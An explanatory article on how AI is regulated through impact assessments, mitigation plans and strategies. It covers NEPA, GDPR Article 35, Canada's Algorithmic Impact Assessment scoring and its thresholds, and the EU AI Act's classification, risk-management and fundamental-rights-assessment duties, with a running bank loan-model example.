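# How AI Is Regulated Through Impact Assessments, Mitigation Plans and Strategies, and Where These Fall Short for General-Purpose Systems

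## What are impact assessments, mitigation plans and AI strategies?

An AI impact assessment is a structured written account of how an AI system may affect people and how serious those effects would be. Organisations usually write one before they put the system to use. The mitigation plan that follows sets out the measures the organisation commits to taking to reduce the risks it has found, who is responsible for each measure, and how each will be checked. In an AI strategy, a government or agency sets aims, responsibilities and resources for AI in general, without judging any single system. Most regulation of AI relies on some mix of the three.

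A bank might want to use a statistical model to score loan applications. The model estimates the chance of default from an applicant's income, debts, repayment history and postcode, and the bank refuses anyone above a cut-off. In its impact assessment, the bank would describe the model's purpose, the data and the people affected, then identify how the model could harm them. For example, the bank might test the model on old loans and find that it would have rejected 6% of borrowers who repaid, and 11% of those in one poorer district. The assessment would record this gap, its probable cause (the postcode), the number of applicants affected each year, and the effect on those refused, who must then borrow at a higher rate or go without.

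The mitigation plan turns this into tasks. The head of credit risk removes the postcode and retests by March. A loan officer rereads every refusal close to the cut-off. An analyst compares error rates by district each month, and the bank goes back to manual scoring if the gap exceeds three percentage points. If the gap falls from five points to two, the remaining two are the residual risk, and someone with authority in the bank has to decide whether to accept it.

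A finance ministry's AI strategy might make the banking supervisor responsible for credit models and pay for twenty examiners who understand them. The strategy would not mention this bank, but if the ministry never hires the examiners, the bank's assessment may go unread by anyone outside the bank.

### From environmental law to algorithms

Impact assessments come from American environmental law. U.S. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and it became law on 1 January 1970. It was the first federal statute to work through an "impact statement", according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *National Environmental Policy Act*. Before a federal agency takes a major action that significantly affects the human environment, the responsible official must write a "detailed statement". The current text, U.S. Congress' *National Environmental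 Policy Act of 1969* (2025), requires the statement to cover reasonably foreseeable effects, unavoidable harmful effects, a range of alternatives (including doing nothing), the relation between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. "Reasonably foreseeable" was added later. The older wording, in U.S. Congress' *42 U.S. Code § 4332* (2015), was "the environmental impact of the proposed action". The agency must consult other agencies with relevant expertise, ask for public comment and make the statement public.

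The Act does not forbid anything. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the US Supreme Court in May 2025, called it "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in E&E News, *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*). An agency can go ahead with a project that it expects to cause serious damage, as long as it documents the damage properly and no other law stops it. The Court also held that agencies need not assess separate projects that the proposed one might lead to, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explained in *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). That limit is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the method to AI, because the most important models are mainly a base for other people to build on.

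*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, recounts that private firms have written these assessments for as long as agencies have, because the Act covers any project that needs federal money or a federal permit. It also traces the method's spread into human rights, sentencing and police surveillance. The E-Government Act of 2002 required US federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of their information systems. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points out that each agency assessed its own privacy impacts and then asserted that the assessment was adequate.

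Europe put a similar duty on companies. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to bring a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Chiara and Galli, in *Normative Considerations on Impact Assessments in EU Digital Policy*, list the minimum contents:

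- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures that will deal with those risks

European data protection authorities have named nine signs of high risk, and the loan model shows at least three: it scores people, it automates a decision with serious effects, and it can keep someone from getting a contract. The bank does the assessment itself and has to consult the regulator only if the residual risk is still high. Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, the authorities checked risky processing in advance. Chiara and Galli also find that widely used templates, including the French authority's, focus on privacy and data security and often neglect the other rights that Article 35 covers. A bank could complete such a template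 carefully and encrypt all its data, yet barely examine who is refused a loan.

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed an impact assessment for government algorithms. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) took the environmental impact statement as its model. The paper credited such statements with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed, but conceded that they had "by no means solved" environmental degradation. Before committing to a system, an agency would publish its definition of an "automated decision system", disclose each system's purpose and reach, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and plan how outside researchers could examine it later. The public would then comment, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use that the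 agency had failed to correct.

The timing mattered to Reisman and colleagues because agencies can acquire systems without a normal purchase. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. They therefore wanted an assessment however an agency got its system. Their proposal requires more openness than Article 35 of the GDPR, which doesn't require companies to publish their assessments or let outside researchers review them. But it covered only public agencies, so it would not have applied to the bank. A 2019 bill in the US Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have covered large companies and let them decide whether to publish their assessments, but it did not pass. Canada's government adopted an assessment for its own departments, which is a scored questionnaire.

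### What the duty can achieve, and what it measures

Selbst asked what would happen when an actual company came under such a duty. In Selbst's view, an assessment should make the people who build a system think about its social effects early, while the system is still easy to change. It should also leave a record of their decisions and reasons that regulators and legislators can learn from. Selbst thought that algorithms were exactly the kind of project the method suits, because their effects are unknown and hard to measure, their builders could estimate those effects but have too little reason to, and the public has no other way to learn about them.

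Regulators require assessments because they know too little about the systems, but for the same reason they have to rely on the firm to carry them out. This gives the firm considerable discretion, which it exercises under pressure to make money and avoid liability. Selbst expects the early-thinking goal to be met only in organisations that feel some social obligation beyond compliance. The record-keeping goal can be met even when the work is half-hearted. If the bank's compliance officer fills in the assessment after the model is finished, it comes too late to prompt early thinking, but a note that the team tested the postcode and decided to keep it could still be valuable to a supervisor three years later.

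This may slightly overstate how well assessments serve the second goal. A firm that fears lawsuits has a reason to write less down as well as to change less, and the public learns nothing from a record that only the firm holds. Selbst does grant that assessments will probably not be "effective enough to be the final word", that facial recognition may call for stricter rules at once, and that reformers may get only one chance to legislate, in which case a stopgap would be a mistake. The argument for assessments is that legislators who write stricter rules without them lack some of the information they need.

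Metcalf, Moss and colleagues identify another weakness in what assessments measure. They define an "impact" as a proxy that the parties to an assessment agree on so that they can act, whereas a harm is what happens to a person. Environmental assessors estimate how much a project would change the level of pollutants in a river, but that figure doesn't include the illness of someone who drinks the water. In the bank's case, 11 in 100 against 6 in 100 is an impact, and the harm is a particular family's lost flat or a loan at a ruinous rate. The measurement is also incomplete, because the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to and has to guess for everyone it refused. Metcalf and colleagues call the assessment of impacts "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor".

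Metcalf and colleagues' starkest case is the assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which the company commissioned from the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility in 2018. The consultants worked from the standard catalogue of rights and reported an "actual impact" on security, privacy and freedom of expression, for example because accounts that spread hate speech might stay online. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment never mentioned the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. It mentioned genocide twice, once in connection with Facebook's removal of military officials and once with the help Facebook could offer victims. Public pressure and the assessment did lead Facebook to remove accounts linked to the military, including the commander-in-chief's.

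A single voluntary assessment, written after the event, cannot establish how often measured impacts differ this much from actual harms. Drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability depends above all on a forum, meaning someone outside the assessed organisation who can question its account and demand changes. Facebook's assessment illustrates the problem, because the company answered to no such forum. A company that acts as its own forum can gradually come to define what the law requires, which Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call "legal endogeneity".

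### The common cycle, in standards and in law

Most current guidance on AI risk sets out the same process. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, addresses the risks it will not accept, and monitors the system in use. When something changes, the organisation repeats the process. "Risk" here means the combination of likelihood and severity.

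The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides risk management into four functions in its AI Risk Management Framework, which Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*. "Map" covers the context and the people with a stake in the system, "measure" covers the likelihood and size of the harms, and "manage" covers the controls and monitoring. "Govern" establishes who oversees this work and who is accountable for it. NIST has added a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The profile addresses hazards that a loan model does not have, such as confabulation (fluent false statements), and recommends testing systems before deployment and disclosing incidents.

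The international standards bodies ISO and IEC divide the work among several documents. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's policies, roles, objectives and continuous improvement. A company can be certified under it, but certification would show only that the bank runs a proper management system, without evaluating the loan model. ISO/IEC 23894 offers techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing impacts on individuals and society.

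These documents are voluntary, and no authority will fine the bank for ignoring NIST's guidance. Article 35 is law, and a bank that skips a required assessment breaks it, whatever certificates the bank holds. The EU's AI Act also requires the developers of certain systems to have a documented risk-management system. But the laws leave much of the method open. Chiara and Galli class impact assessment as co-regulation, in which legislators set the goals and the procedure and the regulated organisation does the analysis. Standards supply the missing detail, so a voluntary document can shape how companies carry out a compulsory task.

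### Developers, deployers and general-purpose models

Responsibility for an AI system usually falls on the developer, which builds it (EU law says "provider"), and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applicants is both if its own statisticians built the model. If it bought the model from a software company, that company is the developer and knows how the model works, while the bank knows the applicants.

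This arrangement is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which is an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the most familiar example. The bank might use one to summarise applicants' documents and draft refusal letters, while a hospital and a games studio use the same model for purposes its developer never considered. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and chooses and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. The bank's agent might ask an applicant for missing payslips, compare them with other records and send out the decision, in an order that no employee set beforehand.

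The draft AI Act borrowed from product safety law and treated the developer of an AI system like the maker of a dishwasher, who knows best how to make it safe. In *Expert opinion*, the law professor Lilian Edwards (2022) used an example supply chain to show why this is difficult to apply to AI services. An academic puts a training algorithm online, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company sells access to the model, and a government department buys that access to deliver a public service. The use may become high-risk only at the last step, when the department may have no access to the model itself or its training data, and no contractual right to change either. The developer at the start of the chain can say it intended no high-risk use.

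### What the method assumes

An assessor has to know how a system will be used. In the bank's document, the use determines who counts as affected, how a mistake harms them and what the alternative would have been. If a landlord uses the same model to screen tenants, the figure of 6 in 100 no longer applies. Edwards describes a facial recognition product that one customer might use to control entry to a prison and another to watch shoppers for targeted advertising, and calls a full evaluation of its risk in the abstract "an impossibility".

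The method also needs a responsible party who understands the system. Selbst would let firms assess themselves only because they have this knowledge. Yet large models are opaque even to specialists, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe industry teams that regard documentation as time-consuming and optional and often keep inadequate logs. They write about auditors, but a developer's own assessor has to work from the same poor records. In a supply chain like the one Edwards describes, the organisation responsible for a use may know the least about the model.

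Finally, the system has to stay as it was when it was assessed, as a dam mostly does. As Edwards notes, AI products change their behaviour with new data, uses and integrations, and their risks change too. The early schemes partly allowed for this. Article 35 requires organisations to check that their processing still matches the assessment, and AI Now wanted agencies to renew theirs. This is manageable for the loan model because the bank decides when to retrain it and can rerun the tests. But if a bank rents a general-purpose model over the internet, the developer may replace it overnight. The analyst can still compare error rates every month, but the assessment on file will no longer describe the system in use.

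## How does an impact assessment arrive at a risk level?

After describing a system and the people it affects, an assessor has to decide how serious the risk is, because the duties that follow usually depend on it. Canada's federal government scores the risk by adding up points. Before a federal department uses software to make decisions about people or businesses, it must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This also applies to software that only assists the official making the final decision, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes administrative rules for the rest of the federal government.

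### Canada's questionnaire

The current version of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers about risk add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169 points. Up to 55 of these come from questions about the data and up to 52 from questions about the impact on people and the environment. The remaining sections cover the project (22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that Secretariat staff set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others.

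The mitigation answers give a separate score of up to 77 points for measures such as consultation, bias testing, audit trails and a way to appeal. If the department gets at least 80% of these points, it takes 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

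Each level brings its own safeguards. These are the main ones in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
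| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for each refusal | Individual, for each refusal | Individual, for each refusal |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plan for system failure | None | None | Required | Required |
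| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to increase transparency, strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV and did not change the minimum numbers of experts. It proposed requiring a notice at every level and an assistant deputy minister's approval for systems at Levels I and II.

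The biggest change is from Level II to Level III, where a human must make the final decision. This may protect people less than it seems to. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who all worked on the policy at the Secretariat, warn in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* of automation bias, the tendency to see a system's output as objective or neutral.

### The cliff at 62 points

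Suppose a department wants to use software to decide disability claims, and the department's answers to the assessment give a raw score of 90. That is 53% of 169, so the system is in Level III. The score falls by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which is 61.6. With 61 points, the system stays in Level III. One more point would lower the score to 76.5, or 45%, and move the system to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the software could then refuse claims without an official's involvement, and the head of the department would no longer have to approve the system.

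The 62nd mitigation point lowers the score by 13.5 points, while the 61 before it and the 15 after it have no effect. That point can come from a minor measure. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an older version of the questionnaire, the department earned one point for logging when staff overrode the system and another for consulting other parts of the government.

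The deduction moves raw scores of about 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I, scores of about 86 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and scores of about 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. It does not change the level for the other three-quarters of possible scores.

Any scheme with levels has cutoffs, and this one sensibly limits how far mitigation can lower a system's level. The deduction is never more than 15%, so mitigation can't bring a system down by more than one level, and a system that scores above 150 stays in Level IV however many safeguards the department lists. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would keep this limit while making any one answer matter less. As things stand, a team can see exactly where the cutoff is. The Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, invites departments to use it as often as they need during design.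 A team with 61 points may add another real safeguard, or it may interpret one of the questions more favorably to itself.

The safeguards the directive then requires do not lower the level. If they did, a Level III system would drop to Level II once an official took over the final decisions, as Level III requires, and the department would no longer need the official. The level changes only when the department completes a new assessment with updated information. But the department has to repeat the assessment before launch, and some of the measures it has built by then could earn mitigation points, so a system just above the threshold between two levels might still drop to the lower one.

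The level is therefore mostly a rating of the risk before mitigation, with one fixed reduction. It is a poor guide to the risk that remains after mitigation, which someone has to judge separately.

### When nobody knows the answer

In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. An earlier version of the tool contained the same instruction. The instruction is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department that isn't sure it has a safeguard gets no credit for it, but it also means that a department that knows less about its system gets a lower risk score.

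This matters most for software that a department rents and cannot inspect. The algorithm section covers whether the system can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning in use, and how it uses protected characteristics such as race or sex. Suppose a department that fully understood a system would give it all 15 points in that section and a total of 95, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department can answer none of those questions and the lowest option in each is worth zero points, the total is 80, or 47%, which lowers the system to Level II without any evidence that it is less risky.

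The rule is easier to defend at the start of a project, when hardly anyone can answer all 65 questions. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, for example, rated a prototype AI assistant for a backlog of federal pay cases at Level II while it was still in design. If every unknown counted as the worst case, most early drafts would score far too high and departments would learn to ignore them. But by the final version, an unanswered question about how a system works is itself a risk, and the Secretariat could reasonably require departments to give it the highest score.

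Expert reviewers catch some of these errors. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first check the answers against the available evidence to confirm the level, and should go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. However, review starts at Level II, so if missing knowledge puts a system in Level I, no outside expert has to look at the answers. Reviewers also cannot confirm what a model can do if its developer has not found out. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for mandatory safety cases for advanced AI, with safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, so a gap in the evidence would count against the system.

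### What gets lost in the total

Employment and Social Development Canada used the questionnaire for a machine-learning model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. The department has had about 300,000 of these a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the department closes the cases where the model predicts no change.

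The system scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. Eighteen came from questions about data. The model's connection to other IT systems added four points. Its effects on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests added one point each, also four in total. The department chose "little to no impact" for economic interests, then wrote in the next answer that in the worst case the model would wrongly close the claim of someone who was owed more money. It put the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90%, but didn't estimate how many people would be underpaid. It justified three of its other ratings with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog.

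Staff check a random sample of closed cases and recalculate a benefit if the claimant contacts them. But Level I required no notice to claimants, so an underpaid person might have no reason to ask for a recalculation.

Better answers would have produced a higher score here, but adding up the points also causes problems. In the current version, the sections on the decision and its impact are worth 60 points together. A system that scored the maximum in both and no points anywhere else would get 36%, which is Level II. Such a system is unlikely, because software that can do serious, lasting harm usually handles personal data as well. Still, no single answer can put a system in a high level. The directive describes Level IV decisions as often having "irreversible and perpetual" effects, and a system could fit that description but score only Level II. The Secretariat could prevent this by setting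 a minimum level for any system whose effects are both severe and irreversible.

Adding up the points also treats each answer as independent of the others. Poor training data adds the same number of points whether the software sorts applications for fishing licences or for asylum, although the same mistake would harm an asylum seeker far more. Officials chose the point values, so a four-point answer does not mean that anyone measured its risk as four times that of a one-point answer.

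Kaye, of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, adds that people can misread a score or use it for something it cannot support, especially when they have little guidance. Self-assessment increases that danger because the department that wants the system also chooses the answers. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) also warns governments against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics".

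### Grids and written judgements

Data protection assessments usually rate each harm separately. The assessor estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, often on a scale of three or four steps, then uses a grid to look up the risk level for that pair of ratings. The bank that scores loan applications might list two harms. It is certain to refuse some applicants who would have repaid, which is moderately serious for each of them. A leak of every applicant's financial records is unlikely but would be severe. Both harms might be rated "high", but the bank would still see two problems that need different measures. Canada's questionnaire would add the points for both into one total that doesn't show them separately.

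The risk level in a grid also depends on how the assessor combines likelihood and severity. On a five-step scale, a harm rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity has the same sum as a harm rated 3 for both, but multiplying gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second. Multiplication looks more exact than it is, because a severity of 3 is only a label such as "serious" written as a number. Many organisations skip the arithmetic and decide which cells count as high. They still have to estimate likelihood. The bank can use its old loans to estimate how likely wrongful refusals are, but for a new model with no record of use, the estimate is mostly a guess, and an unlikely but catastrophic harm may end up in a low-risk cell.

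The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, relies more on written reasoning. In November 2024 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first analyse a system's context to decide whether it needs a closer look. They consult the people it may affect, judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and then write a mitigation plan. They do not add these judgements up into a total. A bank that followed the method could explain that the applicants it refuses in one poor district have no other lender nearby, which a fixed questionnaire would probably miss. But two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same model, and an official with fifty such assessments would struggle to decide which system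 to examine first.

In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues try to combine detailed reasoning with some calculation. They were responding to the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, which sorted systems into four risk categories mainly by field of use. They think this could make the rules too strict for one system and too lenient for another in the same field, so they propose assigning the categories to scenarios instead. The same system could then be high-risk in some circumstances and minimal-risk in others.

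Their model comes from research on climate risk and has four components:

- the hazard, meaning the source of possible harm, such as biased data or an opaque model
- exposure, meaning the people, property, rights or values within its reach
- vulnerability, meaning whatever makes those people easier to harm, such as poverty, age or the lack of a supervisory body
- the response, meaning the laws and safeguards that already reduce the risk

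Assessors spend most of their effort tracing how these factors interact. Some factors contribute to the risk independently, so adding them up gives a fair approximation. Others compound one another, as when a model overfits unrepresentative data. Others cascade, as when a model's opacity makes it unpredictable, which then makes it hard to manage. In the bank's case, a biased postcode variable would add more to the risk in a district where people are poor and have no other lender, and less if a loan officer reliably rechecks refusals.

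Novelli and colleagues then use a proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy to weigh the rights a system threatens against the burden that regulation places on other rights and interests. They also count the risks that regulation creates, such as harm from whatever replaces a banned system.

The scenarios reflect how harm happens better than a sum does, but they take more work and knowledge. The assessor chooses which scenarios to include and can make a system look safe by leaving out the worst one. Novelli and colleagues criticised the draft Act for adding a fundamental rights assessment without a clear method. Their method would give assessors a structure, but two of them could still disagree about how strongly the factors interact.

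### The case for points

Canada's method has advantages over these alternatives. The same answers always lead to the same level, so a department cannot negotiate its safeguards case by case. Dawn Hall of the Secretariat explained to Kaye that the score ties the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. The department also gets its level and a link to its duties as soon as it has answered the questions. A government with many systems and few specialists needs a way to decide which systems should get expert attention.

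The tool makes only the arithmetic consistent. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* notes that the Secretariat has issued a separate guide to make the answers more consistent, which suggests that departments had been reading the questions differently. The tool's speed is also a drawback if a department treats the result as the end of the analysis. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper on the tool's design, lists evidence of "due diligence" that may limit liability among the merits of impact assessments, but a department could hope for that benefit even from a careless assessment.

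The best argument for the method is that departments must post their final results on a public website. The unemployment benefits assessment shows every answer with its points, so anyone can add up the 30 points, see that a connection to other IT systems counted for as much as four kinds of harm to people, and object. In a written assessment, the assessor can weigh such factors just as oddly without anyone being able to tell. Kaye found that for immigration lawyers in Canada, these documents are the main public source on the software that helps decide their clients' cases.

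If missing knowledge raises the score, a score like this is useful for deciding which systems need closer examination. Under the current instruction, missing knowledge lowers the score, so a department could face fewer checks for renting a model it barely understands than for building a simpler one itself.

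## Which uses of AI must be assessed by law today?

As of December 2026, the GDPR is still the main EU law that requires a bank to assess its loan model. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds a risk management duty for developers and a fundamental rights assessment for some deployers, but in July 2026 the EU postponed both until December 2027 at the earliest. Colorado passed a broad assessment duty in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. US federal agencies must assess their more consequential uses of AI, and since January 2026 so must many businesses that handle Californians' personal data.

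### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's strict duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the official text in the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act is through product safety law. It does so if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that is itself such a product also counts. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed this route. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery now falls mainly under its own regulation, and the Commission must add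 matching AI requirements to that regulation that apply by August 2028.

The other way is through the list of uses in Annex III of the Act (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Essential services include credit, so the list includes software that scores loan applicants, but not software that detects financial fraud.

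A developer can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk. Article 6 allows this in four cases:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review
- it only prepares for an assessment in a listed area

A program that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify under the first. The bank's model cannot, because it uses personal data to evaluate people. This is called profiling, and Article 6 always treats it as high-risk in a listed area.

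Developers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. A developer that claims one must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show its reasons to a national authority on request. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and warned that the Act's broad definitions could open loopholes. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to drop registration for exempted systems, but Parliament and the member states refused. They did shorten the entry, which still names the exemption, but the amendment deletes the developer's summary of its reasons. A journalist or a rejected applicant can therefore find out that a company claimed an exemption, but will have trouble finding out why.

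The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to give companies guidelines, with examples, on which AI systems count as high-risk. In May it was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

Classification depends mostly on what the developer says a system is for, which is hard to apply to a model with no single purpose. The amendment's new ban on software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent has been in force since 2 December 2026. It also covers a system that its developer never intended for this use, if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

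### What the developer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the developer of a high-risk system has to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The steps are close to the common cycle in NIST's and ISO's guidance:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose.
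2. Estimate and evaluate those risks, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data from the system's actual use.
4. Adopt measures against them.

The developer should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for any remaining risk, and give deployers the information and training they need.

Suppose a software company sells the loan model to banks. It removes the postcode, and the gap in wrongful refusals between districts falls from five points to two. Article 9 requires that the residual risk, for each hazard and for the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable". It sets no measure of what is acceptable and in practice leaves the judgement to the company. The company must test against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, so it can't decide after the test that two points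 is acceptable, but it could set the threshold at three before testing.

The process also covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This is partly fair, since a software company cannot make a bank hire enough loan officers. But read literally, it means the company need not consider a serious risk that no redesign would reduce, even though such a risk is a good reason to keep a system off the market.

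Before sale, the developer must also show that the system meets Article 9 and the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. This is called a conformity assessment. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the developer checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it. In the remaining area, biometrics, the Act can require an independent assessor, known as a notified body, but a developer that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose to do the assessment itself. The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

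AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on official standards instead of a notified body. A manufacturer that adds AI can still do this, as long as it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

The best excuse for so much self-assessment is a shortage of assessors. The amendment lets existing product-safety bodies assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. It also reduces paperwork for more firms. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a new "small mid-cap" category of companies with fewer than 750 employees can now use simplified technical documentation.

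### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 will require a bank to record facts that it can find out but its software company cannot, such as that the people it refuses have no other lender nearby. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

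The EU AI Act does not require most private employers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A retailer that screens job applicants with AI, for example, does not need one, even though Annex III lists employment as a high-risk use. The GDPR will usually still require the retailer to carry out a data protection impact assessment.

The assessment has six parts:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
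- how long and how often it will use the system
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, given what the developer has disclosed
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure

American environmental law requires assessments to consider alternatives, and the GDPR requires them to consider whether the use is necessary and proportionate. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires neither, so a town council could complete the assessment without considering whether it needs the software. The Act's recitals suggest consulting affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it.

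The deployer carries out the assessment before first use, may rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, and must update the information when something changes. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator doesn't have to approve the assessment or even reply. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get the documents through the regulator if their work requires it. Public authorities, but not banks, must also enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, which is open to the public except for areas such as policing and migration. Several outsiders can therefore see at least part of an assessment, but whether any of them becomes the forum that Metcalf and colleagues called for depends on their staffing and interest.

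The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in, which the Commission published in draft on 16 November 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, wrote it with help from the fundamental rights agency. The questionnaire follows the six parts of Article 27. An accompanying draft notice explains which deployers must do an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the developer's. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. It plans to turn the questionnaire into an online tool later.

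The European network of national human rights institutions had asked for public consultation on the template, among other things (ENNHRI, 2025). An earlier academic paper, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), set out the main elements of a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, to which national authorities can add stricter scrutiny before deployment, whereas the Act's rules for developers are uniform across the EU so that products can circulate freely.

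The 2026 amendment lets deployers copy relevant parts of their GDPR assessment into the new one, or refer to them, so the bank does not have to describe the same model twice. But the new assessment could also repeat the old one's omissions. If the bank used one of the templates that Chiara and Galli criticised, the copied parts will contain little about discrimination, a gap the new assessment was supposed to fill.

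### Why the EU postponed the duties

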